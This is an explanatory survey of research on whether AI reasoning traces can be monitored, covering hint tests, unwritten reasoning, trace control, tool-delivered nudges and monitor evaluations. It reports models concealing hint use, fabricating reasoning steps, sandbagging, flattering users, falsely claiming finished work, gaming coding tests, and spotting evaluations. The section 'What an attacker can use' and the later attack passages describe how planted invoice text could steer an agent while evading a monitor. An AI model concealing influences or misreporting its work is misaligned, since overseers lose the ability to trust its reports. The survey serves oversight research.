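Hint tests compare inputs and outputs, so researchers have to infer what happened in between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku using circuit tracing, which maps how a model's internal features contribute to its output.

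*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports a case in which a user gave a model a difficult calculation with a proposed answer and asked it to check the result. The visible reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation that confirmed the answer, but a map of the model's internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the proposed answer without trying to solve the problem.

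For example, suppose the last step of a problem is to multiply by five, and the user has proposed 4 as the answer. A model can work backwards from 4 to get 0.8, write that down as the result of the previous step, and then multiply by five to reach 4, as if it had calculated forwards.

A reader commenting on Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* compares this with how Claude writes rhyming verse, first picking the word that will end the line and then finding a way to reach it. That method is useful in a poem, but a calculation worked out to reach a chosen answer is worthless as a check on that answer.

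Here the user's suggestion affected the answer and also produced a false step in the visible reasoning. When the user proposed no answer, the model guessed and falsely wrote that it had used a calculator. These are two individual examples from a small model that wasn't trained to reason at length, and they don't show how common the behaviour is. A monitor could catch the backwards calculation by recomputing the false step, but it couldn't recompute a judgement such as which supplier is more reliable.

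### When the influence takes work

METR replied to these findings in an August 2025 paper. It argued that researchers had mostly tested hints so simple that a model didn't need to reason about them. A trace should be more informative when the model needs written reasoning to use a hint or other influence.

METR tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B:

1. It collected difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept, for each model, those that the model failed in all ten attempts. A correct answer then almost certainly came from the hint.
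2. It wrote 131 hints, some of which gave the answer directly, while others hid it in a calculation or puzzle.
3. It measured how well each model could solve each hint when it had to answer immediately. If the model gave the right answer at most 1% of the time, METR classed the hint as requiring written reasoning.
4. It gave the models the problems with the hints and examined the traces behind the correct answers.

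In 21,272 runs with hints that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model might have failed both to mention the hint and to show the main steps it took to use it. Those three may have been labeling errors.

METR used a looser standard than the usual one. Suppose the hint is 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace fails the usual test because it gives a false source for the numbers. METR counts it as faithful in a relaxed sense because a reader can follow the calculation. By the usual standard, models' traces were unreliable even with complex hints. The looser standard is enough for a monitor that only has to detect that something odd is going on, but a monitor looking for an outsider's text also has to identify where the numbers came from.

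METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge whether a model had used a hint. The judge saw the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the hint. It had a recall of 99.3% and a false alarm rate of 3.8%. Recall was about 99% even for the simplest hints, which models often failed to mention.

The judge could probably do this because a hard mathematics problem normally needs a long solution. If a trace reaches the right answer without one, the missing steps show that something else led the model to it. An agent choosing between two suppliers can give a sensible reason in one sentence, so its trace can leave out an influence without looking incomplete.

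Other features of the experiment made detection easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time, so METR used a prompt that pushed the models to use them. That prompt may also have made the models talk about the hints more. The runs without hints used different prompts and easier problems, so the judge may have picked up on those differences. METR expects monitors to miss simple influences, such as a wish to flatter the user.

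Newer models show the same contrast between simple and complex hints. *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer releases have since overtaken. All 11 sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, and did so more often than they would have chosen the same answers by chance. The difference from chance ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and one of Nvidia's models to 38 points for GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation, it was at most 5 points.

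Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often, but GPT-5.5 was the most likely to conceal that it had followed one. The test used only 60 questions per model. It also can't show whether models that ignored the complex hints were unable to work them out or unwilling to use them.

In a second experiment, Dhoot encoded hints in five kinds of puzzle, some of which a model could solve without writing anything. Models that followed a hint still concealed it in no more than 30% of cases. They usually wrote out reasoning they didn't need, a habit Korbak and colleagues call propensity. Dhoot warns that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

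### Should anyone read the text as thought?

These tests check whether a trace is a true report of a model's thinking, but a more basic objection is that the text may not be a report at all. Kambhampati and colleagues made this case in an ICML 2026 position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* The habit they object to is common. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that use chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret models.

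In September 2026, several of the same researchers added experimental evidence. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial word problems. In one problem, the model must work out the number of organs in a salt marsh, which depends on how many manatees live there and how many organs each has. The quantities each step should use are known, so a program can check every line of a trace.

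The models trained on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. Only 0.5% of their correct answers came with an invalid trace at 15 operations, compared with 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23 operations. Just over half of those invalid traces at 23 operations had no errors of form or arithmetic. The program found their mistakes only by comparing them with the problem, and the mistake was usually a step that used the wrong quantity.

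Some of the correct answers were probably lucky, because a program that always answered zero would have got about 15% right. The check is also strict, since a step fails if it uses the wrong quantity, even when the right one has the same value.

Puduppully and colleagues then trained models on traces from other problems. These models wrote only irrelevant traces but got 82% of problems of familiar length right. A model trained to answer without a trace got 88% right, so the irrelevant text wasn't helping. The researchers also scrambled the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace. The model trained on these traces got 75% of the 15-operation problems right, compared with 25% for the model without traces, so partly unreadable text can help a model reach the right answer.

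These results don't refute METR's argument. An invalid trace can be faithful, for example when a model makes the mistake it writes down but gets the right answer by luck. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure faithfulness or test a monitor. METR doesn't treat the trace as a narrative either. It compares the trace to a scratchpad for difficult work, and judges it by how well a reader can use it to detect what the model is doing.

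By that standard, the most worrying result is that validity fell quickly as problems became longer than those in training. The models were trained only on valid traces and had no incentive to hide anything. A developer who tests a monitor on an agent's handling of routine invoices can't assume that the traces will be as informative on unusual ones. But the models had only 124 million parameters, so the size of the drop is only weak evidence about commercial systems.

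### Hints that arrive through a tool

Most hint studies put the hint in the user's message, but an outsider's text usually reaches an agent through a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared these two routes using the same text. They gave 15 open-weight models questions people disagree on, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The models also received material that revealed the user's views, either in the user's message or as a tool result. This material either summarised those views directly or consisted of raw e-mails, notes or browsing records.

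The researchers checked whether the reasoning behind answers that matched the user's views recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the material came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material.

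OLMo seldom followed the material from tools, so its large gap is less alarming than it looks. Measured as a share of all cases, as in the example with 500 questions, unrecorded tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the material came from a tool.

Telling the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably help. It narrowed the difference between the two routes on seven models and widened it on four others. For four of the seven models where it narrowed, the main reason was that they became less open about material in the user's message.

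Gema and colleagues don't know why it matters whether a hint arrives in a user message or a tool result. Models may learn in training to treat tool results differently, or they may just have different habits for reporting information from users and from tools. The experiment is also simpler than real agent work, with a single tool call that the researchers wrote themselves. The material contained a user's preferences, which it can be reasonable to follow. Still, the experiment is the most direct evidence that hint tests with user messages may overstate how often an agent will mention an outsider's influence.

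How an influence is presented also affects whether a monitor detects it. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) presented the same nudge either as an instruction to act on it secretly or as a casual aside. Both changed the models' behaviour, but in two of four settings, a monitor's detection rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower for the aside. Unlike an aside, an instruction to keep something secret gives the model something conspicuous to discuss. Ordinary developer instructions to stay focused on the task lowered the detection rate further, to as little as 5%, without removing the nudge's effect.

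### What an attacker can use

An attacker who wants to keep the trace from mentioning an influence gains most from a simple one, such as a remark that makes one option look slightly better. By contrast, an attack that makes the bill-paying agent search old e-mails, combine account details and plan several transfers requires the kind of work that METR found in traces almost every time.

Suppose the agent has to choose between standard and express processing, and the supplier's file contains a note that customers like this one usually prefer express. The agent chooses express and writes that paying promptly avoids late fees. The reason is sensible, and the note may have had no effect. To find out whether it did, someone would have to run the agent many times with and without the note, as a hint test does. A monitor that reads a single trace can't make that comparison.

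An influence can be easy for a model to pick up without being explicit. The models in Gema and colleagues' study were less open about views they had to infer from raw material than about views stated in a summary, but the inference was easy. When the researchers asked 11 of the models directly which side the material favoured, each was right more than 80% of the time. The influences most likely to go unmentioned are those that a model can absorb without working anything out and that don't look like a request.

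This limits what an attacker can do unnoticed. A nudge towards express processing costs the user only a small fee, while a transfer to a stranger's account is visible in the agent's actions whatever its reasoning contains. The attacker also can't rely on the agent leaving the note out of its reasoning, since many models acknowledge using simple hints more often than not. Attackers usually can't see the trace to check whether the agent mentioned the note.

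Whether a task is simple also depends on the model. In Dhoot's experiment, most models had to write out their work to decode a hint based on multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could decode it without writing out any steps.

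## How much can a model leave out of its written reasoning?

When a hint was too complicated for a model to use without writing out its reasoning, METR found the main steps in the trace almost every time. How far this protects overseers depends on how much a model can work out without writing, and that changes with each new model.

How much a trace has to contain depends on two abilities. The first is unwritten reasoning, which means solving problems without writing out the steps. The second is controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its trace may contain. A model that is good at unwritten reasoning but has little control over its trace doesn't need to write out an easy decision, though it may do so out of habit. A model with the opposite strengths can avoid a word or a topic but still has to write out the hard steps. The leading models were weak at both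 abilities in early 2026, but by September GPT-6 Astra was much better at both.

### Timing reasoning that nobody can see

Researchers can't count steps that a model doesn't write down. They can find out which problems it answers correctly straight away, and how long people need for the same problems. The 2026 paper *Think Fast* built a test suite on this idea:

1. Take problems from several dozen benchmarks, each with an estimate of how long a person would need.
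2. Make the model answer immediately. On most of the benchmarks the answer is a single token, which leaves no room for written steps.
3. Correct the scores for lucky guesses, and fit a curve that shows how success falls as the human time rises.
4. Find the human time at which the model succeeds half the time. This is its time horizon.

The curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the time horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t$ equals $h$, the result is one half. The horizon describes the difficulty of the problems, since the model itself answers at once.

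GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under a minute to about an hour. The researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra may already have reached about 30 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports Astra's results on 37 of the suite's benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5, so the suite no longer had enough hard tasks to show where Astra starts to fail. On the short-answer benchmarks, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. To anchor the curve, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every task. This lowered the horizon to 19 minutes, with an interval from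 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks with no variation in Astra's results gave 9 minutes instead. The researchers considered 15 to 40 minutes the most likely range.

A reader questioned the assumption that Astra would fail all the imaginary tasks. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, solving only 31% of the Sudokus and 15% of the KenKens (a similar number puzzle) without written reasoning, so it was unlikely to solve much longer ones. When they varied the number and length of the imaginary tasks, the central estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. The measurement is rough, but even the lowest of these estimates is well above GPT-5.5's three minutes.

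Astra's success rate without written reasoning declines very gradually as problems get longer, with $k$ at about 0.55 in the adjusted fit. The curve gives 80% for problems that take a person a minute and a half, 50% at 19 minutes (the horizon) and about 34% at an hour. Astra therefore can't solve every 15-minute problem without writing, even though 15 minutes is within its horizon. An overseer also can't pick a level of difficulty above which the reasoning is bound to appear in the trace.

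Astra's gains were also uneven. On chains of up to ten lookups, where each answer determines the next lookup, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the score rose from 1% to 55%, but on Sudokus it rose only from 25% to 31%. Sixteen benchmarks gave usable horizons of their own, ranging from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours. Their median was two to three minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall horizon, but the median excludes the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved.

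Meaningless text can help a model work on a problem internally, although the dots that Lanham and colleagues tried in 2023 did not. Adding 500 tokens of plain counting after each competition mathematics problem raised Astra's score from 77% to 89%. A model computes something at every token it reads, and Astra can apparently use some of the computation at the counting tokens for the problem. The gain was smaller or absent on the other benchmarks, and ten counting tokens lowered the score on a numerical strategy task by 14 points.

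UK AISI has measured unwritten reasoning only on mathematics competition problems. Its first estimate for Astra, which OpenAI published in the model's system card, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. In December, Taylor and colleagues at the institute published a follow-up. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story on their report, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps. For the earlier models, the figure was at most about 6 minutes.

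The institute's tests and the *Think Fast* suite use different problems, but both point to a large jump within a few months. Its exact size is much less certain.

### Telling a model what its trace may contain

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning might still write it out in full. CoT-Control tests whether models can withhold or alter their written reasoning when asked. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced this suite of over 13,000 tasks in March 2026. Each task combines a problem from an established benchmark in science, general knowledge, tool use or programming with one instruction about the trace. One instruction, for example, forbids the word "chromosome" in a genetics problem. Others require the model to add a given word to every sentence or to write only in lower case. The score is the share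 of traces that comply.

All 13 models did poorly, scoring between 0.1% and 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the instructions 2.7% of the time when they applied to its trace and 61.9% of the time when they applied to its final answer. The models often remarked in the trace that they were breaking the instructions and then kept breaking them, which shows they hadn't misunderstood the task.

Several things affected the scores:

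- Larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect levelled off.
- More reinforcement learning reduced control. In one small open model trained on mathematics, the score fell by more than a factor of ten over the course of training.
- Longer reasoning reduced control.
- Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by up to 4 percentage points.

An automated search for better prompts also raised scores, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction. For example, a prompt that helped a model avoid certain words might do little to help it leave out the spaces between words.

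Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to slip, and a single slip can break a rule. If a model has a 2% chance of slipping in each sentence, it gets through ten sentences without a slip 82% of the time, but through a hundred only 13% of the time. Hard problems therefore help a monitor in two ways, because they make the model write more and make the rule harder to follow.

OpenAI presented the low scores as good news, but did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. It also acknowledged that avoiding a word is only a stand-in for hiding a bad aim, which is what overseers worry about. The test could overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to do that. For example, writing a believable innocent reason for an action is a different skill from writing in lower case. OpenAI proposed using the scores as an early warning and began to include them in its system cards.

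### How much control Astra gained

In September, OpenAI reported a warning sign. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed only 1.7% of the instructions and GPT-5.6 Sol followed 16.1%, while Astra followed 60.9%. The results cover only question-answering tasks, but the rise appeared in all three collections of questions and across eight kinds of instruction. The comparison uses traces of similar length because short traces are easier to control. Astra tends to write shorter traces than Sol, so the gap could be wider in ordinary use.

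In one example from the system card, the model is asked which official had a certain nickname and told to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 wrote about whether to obey, then discussed the question anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and gave the right answer. The example combines both abilities, because a model can recall a name without working anything out, which leaves the trace free for something else. On a physics problem, Astra showed a different kind of control by alternating capital and small letters throughout its trace, as instructed, while writing out a correct calculation that was easy to follow.

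In UK AISI's own test, Astra kept to the rule in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Control still fell considerably in longer stretches of reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the institute's December results, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out what the researchers told them to, but still found it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests gave the models explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

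A developer can also get Astra to write no reasoning at all. OpenAI has no plans to offer customers a mode without reasoning, but in the *Think Fast* suite, a low effort setting and a system prompt that asked for an immediate answer had the same effect. Astra used no reasoning tokens in about 71,000 samples for the counting experiment.

### What Astra leaves out when nobody asks

For most companies, an agent that omits something from its reasoning by default is a bigger worry than one that omits it on request. OpenAI also tested for omission by default. Astra performs a task, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acts as a monitor by reading Astra's trace and answering a question about what it did. The questions cover whether a hint or other change in the input affected the answer, which steps Astra took, and whether it cheated. The score is the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of good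 runs that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

On average across the tests, Astra's traces gave the monitor less useful information than Sol's at most lengths. Much of the difference came from traces that were short or nearly empty. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length. If short traces were the whole explanation, a monitor could treat any very short trace as uninformative.

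That explanation doesn't fit two of the environments, one involving destructive actions and the other using health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer traces gave what looked like an independent reason, so the monitor had trouble detecting the influence. Nobody had told Astra to hide anything. The supplier's note in the earlier example, which said that customers usually prefer express processing, could affect a bill-paying agent in the same way.

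Astra's final answers to these health questions acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. This reverses the pattern Young found in open-weight models, whose traces mentioned hints far more often than their answers did. A company that monitors Astra should therefore check both the trace and the answer for an admission, even though the trace is usually more informative.

Astra's wording was also a problem. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it often described a cheating workaround as a normal way to organise code, which gave the monitor a milder description to judge. Sol was more likely to say that it was getting around the rule. OpenAI doesn't consider Astra's wording proof of deliberate concealment, and it may come from motivated reasoning, in which the model settles on a convenient action and then describes it favourably.

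UK AISI found that Astra's reasoning was also more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more unclear phrases, though most of it was still understandable. The institute had some preliminary evidence that the reasoning became harder to read in the later turns of a long task, when an agent would be working with material it had collected from outside.

Telling Astra that a monitor would read its trace also made it write less in one of OpenAI's tests. Detection fell further in tests that told Astra to evade monitoring. Asking it to be more open did not make its reasoning easier to monitor. Models from other companies also write about being observed. In 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and 凤凰网科技 reports that Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. Developers therefore can't assume that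 traces from a test look like those from ordinary work.

There is still a limit on what Astra can hide. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide necessary reasoning inside text about something else. When a mathematics problem required at least 1,000 tokens of output, Astra could not solve it without leaving evidence for a monitor that saw the whole run. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that don't require written reasoning. Critics object that a model can write down the harmless parts of a plan and leave out the rest.

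### Why both abilities are growing

In the September system card, OpenAI could not fully explain Astra's increased control. It was fairly confident that it had not directly graded the reasoning to any significant extent, and quite confident that architecture changes were not responsible. Control had risen during reinforcement learning, whereas the March study had found that it fell in the small mathematics model. Astra's control and its unwritten reasoning had also increased together.

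Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied the causes in more detail for OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They linked unwritten reasoning mainly to pretraining and architecture. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models could increase controllability.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

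$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at unwritten reasoning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If the probability were one in four, the perplexity would be 4.

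A plausible explanation is that people often write down a result without the steps that led to it. To predict the result, a model has to work out some of those steps internally, and it gets practice at this throughout pretraining. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the correlation is strong and asks all the leading companies to publish their own figures, as OpenAI has done. The correlation doesn't prove that lower perplexity is the cause, since models with lower perplexity tend to be better in other ways too. But if it is the cause, developers have a difficult choice, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. It would be much easier for them to stop using a particular kind of training data than to stop making models better at prediction.

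The findings on reinforcement learning seem to conflict. It reduced controllability in the March study but increased it in Astra, and Wang and colleagues say that it can increase it. The March result for training over time came from a seven-billion-parameter model whose reinforcement learning covered only mathematics. Astra's training was far broader, so the effect probably depends on what a model is trained to do and perhaps on how capable it already is. Developers can also increase a model's control over its trace by choosing training data written by other models, even if they never grade the trace.

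Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, because a model might have them but seldom use them. They still expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

### Computation that loops

A model's architecture limits how many steps it can take before it has to write something. An ordinary transformer has to write a token to get a result from its top layer back to the bottom one, whereas a looped transformer sends the result back through the same layers before it writes anything.

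Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs each token through its 22 layers twice. This makes it work like a 44-layer model without storing more parameters. In principle, a developer could add more loops, or let the model use more of them on difficult tokens. Each loop gives the model room for more steps that it doesn't write down.

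In September, news reports about Astra's use of looping caused alarm because looping seemed to be a move away from readable reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that total depth matters much more than looping. A model that runs 32 layers twice is no harder to monitor than one that runs 64 different layers once, and may be slightly easier, because the repeated layers have less freedom in what they compute. The article also says that OpenAI reportedly limits its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning readable.

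This is a good argument against treating loops as uniquely dangerous, but it is less reassuring about where they could lead. A developer has to train and store more layers to deepen an ordinary model, but can deepen a looped one without adding parameters, and so may be tempted to add a lot of depth. OpenAI has said that architecture was not responsible for Astra's increased control, but it may still have contributed to unwritten reasoning, where extra depth should have the most direct effect. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the overall fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture.

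### What an outsider gains

An outside attacker benefits from unwritten reasoning even without tampering with the trace. Suppose an attack on the bill-paying agent requires it to match a customer number to an order, the order to a supplier and the supplier to an account. A model that has to write out these links will show a monitor how it arrived at the account. Astra followed chains of ten lookups perfectly without writing anything, so if all the records are already in its context, it may name the account without writing out the links.

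If the records are in separate e-mails, however, the agent has to open each one with a tool. It can leave out why it is opening them, but the tool calls are still logged. The time horizons come from single questions that supply all the necessary information, and UK AISI could not complete its tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent. A 40-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that Astra can hide 40 minutes of office work.

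Controllability is less directly useful to an outsider, because someone has to tell the model what to leave out. CoT-Control puts that instruction in the user's message, which a model is supposed to follow. The same instruction in an invoice the agent reads would be a prompt injection, which the agent should ignore. Astra's score of 60.9% therefore measures what it can do when it accepts the instruction, not how often it would accept one from a tool's output.

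The attack fully succeeds only if the agent carries out the planted action and keeps the planted text out of its trace. Suppose an agent accepts the attacker's instructions in 10% of runs, and in 60% of those it manages to follow the instruction about its trace. In 6% of all runs, the attacker then gets a payment and the trace doesn't mention the invoice's instructions. In another 4%, the agent makes the payment but its trace may reveal the attack. An older model that accepted the instructions equally often, but kept them out of its trace in only 2% of those runs, would leave evidence in nearly all successful attacks.

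Existing experiments with planted text give only indirect evidence of how well a planted instruction could make a model leave something out of its trace. In the OverThink attack, text in a web page led models to solve a puzzle and keep it out of their final answers. This shows that an instruction from a tool can affect what a model leaves out of its answer, but the puzzle still filled the trace. Gema and colleagues found that models were less likely to record the influence of a user's preferences when the information came through a tool, although the material contained no instruction to conceal it.

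A monitor that reads the invoice can also flag such an instruction, whether or not the agent obeys it, because a supplier has no legitimate reason to tell an agent what it may write in its reasoning. An outsider can avoid being flagged this way by giving no instruction and relying on what the agent already tends to leave out. In the health questions, the patient's opinion was an ordinary part of the input, and Astra's traces still tended to give other reasons for its answers.

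Customers who depend on summaries may see even less of the reasoning. In UK AISI's tests, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyber tasks. If the same happens in ordinary use, the company that runs the bill-paying agent could miss an attack that Astra described openly in its raw trace.

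## How much does reading the reasoning add to watching the actions?

A company that runs an agent already has a log of its tool calls, which records any payment the agent sends. Reading the agent's reasoning as well takes extra work, and newer models leave more out of their reasoning. The extra work is worthwhile only if it helps a monitor catch problems it would miss with the log alone.

OpenAI tested this in December 2025 with 13 evaluations covering 24 task environments, summarised in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In the full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the same monitor, normally GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. One read only the agent's reasoning. Another read only the tool calls, their results and the final answer. The third read everything.

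### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can score a monitor only if they know what the agent really did, and they can't take the agent's word for it. OpenAI used three kinds of test to get around this:

| Kind of test | What the researchers know | What the monitor looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A change to the input altered the agent's behaviour | Signs that the change influenced the agent | A medical case with the patient's own diagnosis added |
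| Process | A correct answer requires one of a few known methods | Signs that the agent used one of them | A physics problem about the speed of a particle, with three valid solutions |
| Outcome property | The result itself proves what the agent did | Signs that the agent decided to do it | A programming task that is impossible to pass without cheating |

In the intervention tests, the researchers always tell the monitor that the input contained the change, even when it didn't. The monitor therefore has to find the influence in the agent's text.

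The score is recall multiplied by the share of good runs that the monitor doesn't flag. OpenAI later used the same score for GPT-6 Astra. A monitor that tosses a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags every run scores zero. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare models.

Recall is harder to define in the intervention tests because, as in the hint tests described earlier, a model might have picked the hinted answer anyway. Guan and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused. If $p_0$ is the rate of hinted answers without the hint and $p_1$ the rate with it, then

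$$\text{minimum share caused by the hint} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The minimum share of those hinted answers that depend on the hint is (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or about 71%. A monitor that flags 60% of the hinted answers gets a recall of 0.60/0.71, or 0.85. If it also correctly leaves 90% of the remaining runs unflagged, with and without the hint, its score is 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77.

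This can overstate the monitor's recall. If the model in the example follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, the hint caused about 94% of the hinted answers, but the monitor is scored as having perfect recall once it flags 71% of them. The two figures match only if the model never picks the hinted answer without the hint.

### A correction for noise

Chance can also make a monitor look worse than it is. OpenAI ran each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. Where the change has no effect, about half the questions will still show the behaviour slightly more often with the change, by chance. The original method kept those questions, so it could penalise a monitor for failing to find an influence that didn't exist.

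In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the datasets and the code for the score, along with a correction. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that dropping the questions with small effects isn't enough, because some questions would pass by luck and the same lucky runs would then exaggerate their effect in the score. The new method uses 18 of the 30 runs on each side to decide whether a question's effect is large enough to count, and calculates the score from the other 12.

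The correction changed one of the paper's findings. In a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), a model had seemed to become harder to monitor late in its training. Guan and colleagues found that by then the model was hardly sandbagging, and many of its wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. Under the new method, too few questions remained to report a score for that period.

### What the comparison found

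In almost every setting, the monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than the one that saw only the actions and final answer. The monitor that read everything generally did best.

A monitor can do so well without seeing what the agent did because many of the tests require it to judge why the agent acted, and actions seldom show that. For example, a diagnosis looks the same whether the model worked it out from the symptoms or took it from the patient. The benefit of reading the reasoning therefore depends on the monitor's job. A monitor that only has to stop payments to unfamiliar accounts can get most of what it needs from the log of actions.

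One exception was a set of tasks that asked the model to judge real disputes from an internet forum, where monitors rarely detected when it was siding with the user to please them. Another was a set in which all the tools failed or important information was missing, and some agents falsely told the user that they had finished. Their reasoning didn't always reveal the lie, probably because such a lie takes no planning. Of the models compared, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least informative reasoning, but its actions were relatively informative. All the monitors were OpenAI models, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured OpenAI's agents.

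Longer reasoning generally made agents easier to monitor. Over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, the monitorability score rose early and then mostly held steady, largely following the amount of reasoning the models wrote. Developers can therefore choose a small model that reasons for longer, which is easier to monitor than a larger model that reasons briefly and can nearly match its performance. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". The evidence for this trade-off is limited, since OpenAI trained each model in the comparison only once and one of them didn't fit the trend.

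When OpenAI gave monitors of o4-mini more time to think, those that could read o4-mini's reasoning improved faster than those that saw only its actions.

These results describe models from 2025. The advantage may be smaller for Astra, whose traces are often very short.

### Asking the agent afterwards

If longer reasoning helps, getting the agent to write more might help a monitor. OpenAI tried this by asking models follow-up questions after they had answered, with the original request, reasoning and answer still in the context. Some questions were specific, such as whether the model had meaningfully used the hint, while others just asked whether it had done something "sketchy".

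Asking the model follow-up questions improved the monitor's score on average across four OpenAI models, especially when the original reasoning was short. Asking repeatedly helped more. The improvement came mainly from the new reasoning the model wrote before replying. A monitor that saw only the reply improved less, which suggests the models were more open in their reasoning than in their replies.

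A company needs to pay for these questions only when a run looks doubtful. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary, and they come from ordinary tests in which no outsider tried to influence the agent. If a poisoned invoice has misled the bill-paying agent, the invoice is still in its context when the company questions it, and the agent may sincerely repeat that the user approved both payments.

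### A test with agents

In early results from January 2026, METR measured how much it helps to read the reasoning of agents that work with software. Each agent had an assigned job and a small extra one that wasn't disclosed to the monitor. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of runs without an extra job. When GPT-5 was the agent, monitors caught an average of 52% of the extra jobs without its reasoning and 80% with it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%.

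METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, which may explain why the gain was smaller for Claude. Monitors also caught Claude so often from its actions that there was less room to improve. The figures are uncertain because the test used only six assigned jobs and nine extra ones, and in July 2026 METR corrected the gap for GPT-5 from 58 percentage points to 28.

The strongest monitors did worst on extra jobs that an agent could complete almost entirely in its reasoning, leaving only a short note in a file. Reading the reasoning matters most in these cases because the log of actions contains very little evidence. Monitors also often described an odd action accurately but decided it was a reasonable part of the assigned job. Giving a monitor more to read won't help much if it already has the evidence and misjudges it.

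### Suspicious words and harmless conduct

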